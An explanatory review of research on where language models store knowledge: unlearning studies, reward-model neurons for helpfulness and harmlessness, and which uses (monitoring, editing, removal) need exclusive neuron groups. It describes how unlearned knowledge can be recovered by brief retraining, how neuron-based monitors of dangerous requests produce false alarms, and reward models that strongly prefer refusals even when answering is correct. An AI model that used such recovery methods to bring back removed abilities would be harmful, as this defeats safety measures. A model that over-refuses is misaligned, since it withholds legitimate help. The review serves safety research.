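Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. To test whether it matters which weights these methods change, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted knowledge in a known place. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on questions about invented authors. They then taught the models about more authors by changing only the output vectors of a random 10% of neurons. To make the models forget this second group of authors, they tried changing either the same vectors or those of a different random 10% of neurons.

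Researchers used four unlearning methods and plotted how much the models retained at each level of forgetting. The area under this curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed between the two places by at most 0.018 on average, and no difference was statistically significant. Three published ways of locating the knowledge did worse than choosing neurons at random.

When Lee and colleagues changed the wrong neurons, the neurons that stored knowledge about the authors stayed unchanged, so the changes could only counteract their effect. The knowledge might therefore have been easy to recover, but the study did not test this, as it measured only forgetting and retention.

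Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also tested recovery. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. These were individual weights, not neurons. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups, comparing three published methods with an "oracle" that changes only the weights known to hold the details.

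On email addresses in the smaller model, the results on the first two measures were close. SimNPO, a published method that does not localise, forgot nearly as well as the oracle but did more harm to general performance. It hardly targeted the right weights. Given a weight that holds the details and one that doesn't, SimNPO's changes distinguish them correctly 51.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the oracle's changes and 50% for chance.

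Boglioni and colleagues tested recovery by briefly training the models on other people's details and then asking repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses and SimNPO's leaked more, while the two published methods that do localise left large portions recoverable. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

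The two studies are compatible. A change in the wrong place can hide knowledge about as well as a change in the right place, but the hidden knowledge may be easier to recover. The evidence for easier recovery is weaker, because the oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Running the oracle's procedure on a random set of weights of the same size would isolate the effect of location.

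In an ordinary model nobody knows the right place to edit, so researchers have to estimate it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) did this to make a model that accepts images forget particular people. Changing the feed-forward blocks with the largest tracing effects caused substantial forgetting and little other harm, while changing random blocks also destroyed knowledge that the model should have kept. Attention layers had large tracing effects too, but changing them caused hardly any forgetting. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats location as only one factor in choosing which weights to change.

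### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

A safety team might want to make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it less helpful. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for separate neurons behind these two traits. A reward model scores possible responses, and developers use the scores to train a chat model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, some to prefer helpful responses, some to prefer harmless ones and some to do both. For each trait, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on texts about it.

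Zeroing the harmlessness neurons in the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Zeroing the helpfulness neurons in the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group promotes its own trait and inhibits the other.

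On one test, the harmless-only models preferred a refusal 98.7% of the time when refusing was correct, but preferred an answer only 5.8% of the time when answering was correct. After ablation, these figures were 71.2% and 32.8%, both closer to the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. A weaker preference for refusals would produce much the same pattern, so the models' ability to judge when a refusal is right may not have changed.

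About half of the neurons were shared between the two traits, compared with 30% for random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova then ablated the shared and separate neurons in the models trained for both traits, with these changes in accuracy:

| Neurons ablated | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
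| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Ablating the shared neurons harms both traits, and ablating the separate ones changes little, so neither is a good way to remove one trait and keep the other. The shared neurons may not be specific to these traits, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would be selected for both. They could resemble the support group in the first section's damage table.

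Another experiment suggests that the shared neurons do carry information about the traits. Tanwar and Atanasova copied these neurons' activations from models trained only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness into models trained for both. They scored each test +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests. On harmlessness tests, then, the same neurons can raise or lower accuracy, depending on their activations. Changing one trait alone would probably require adjusting those activations, or the weights that produce them, rather than deleting neurons.

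### Which uses need exclusivity

Whether a second role matters depends on what someone wants to do with the group, and so does whether the group has to contain the whole ability:

| Use | Must the group have no other role? | Must it contain the whole ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring when the model uses an ability | No | No, if it always responds when the model uses the ability |
| Correcting a fact | No, if the edit affects only that fact | No |
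| Blocking an ability in a model that people can only query | Yes, unless the other losses are tolerable | No, if no prompt can reach the rest |
| Removing an ability from a model that others can retrain | Yes, unless the other losses are tolerable or repairable | Yes |

A monitor only reads the neurons, so they can also contribute to other abilities without causing a problem. They do not even have to contribute to the monitored ability, as long as their activations reliably indicate its use. However, the monitor can raise false alarms if other texts also activate them. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of dangerous requests and also responds to 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in 100,000 are dangerous, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

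Removing an ability is much more demanding than editing one. Retraining can repair some of the harm to other abilities, but it may also bring back the removed ability if the deletion was incomplete. Boglioni and colleagues point out that an ordinary model may not store its knowledge in any one place. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to chosen weights during training.
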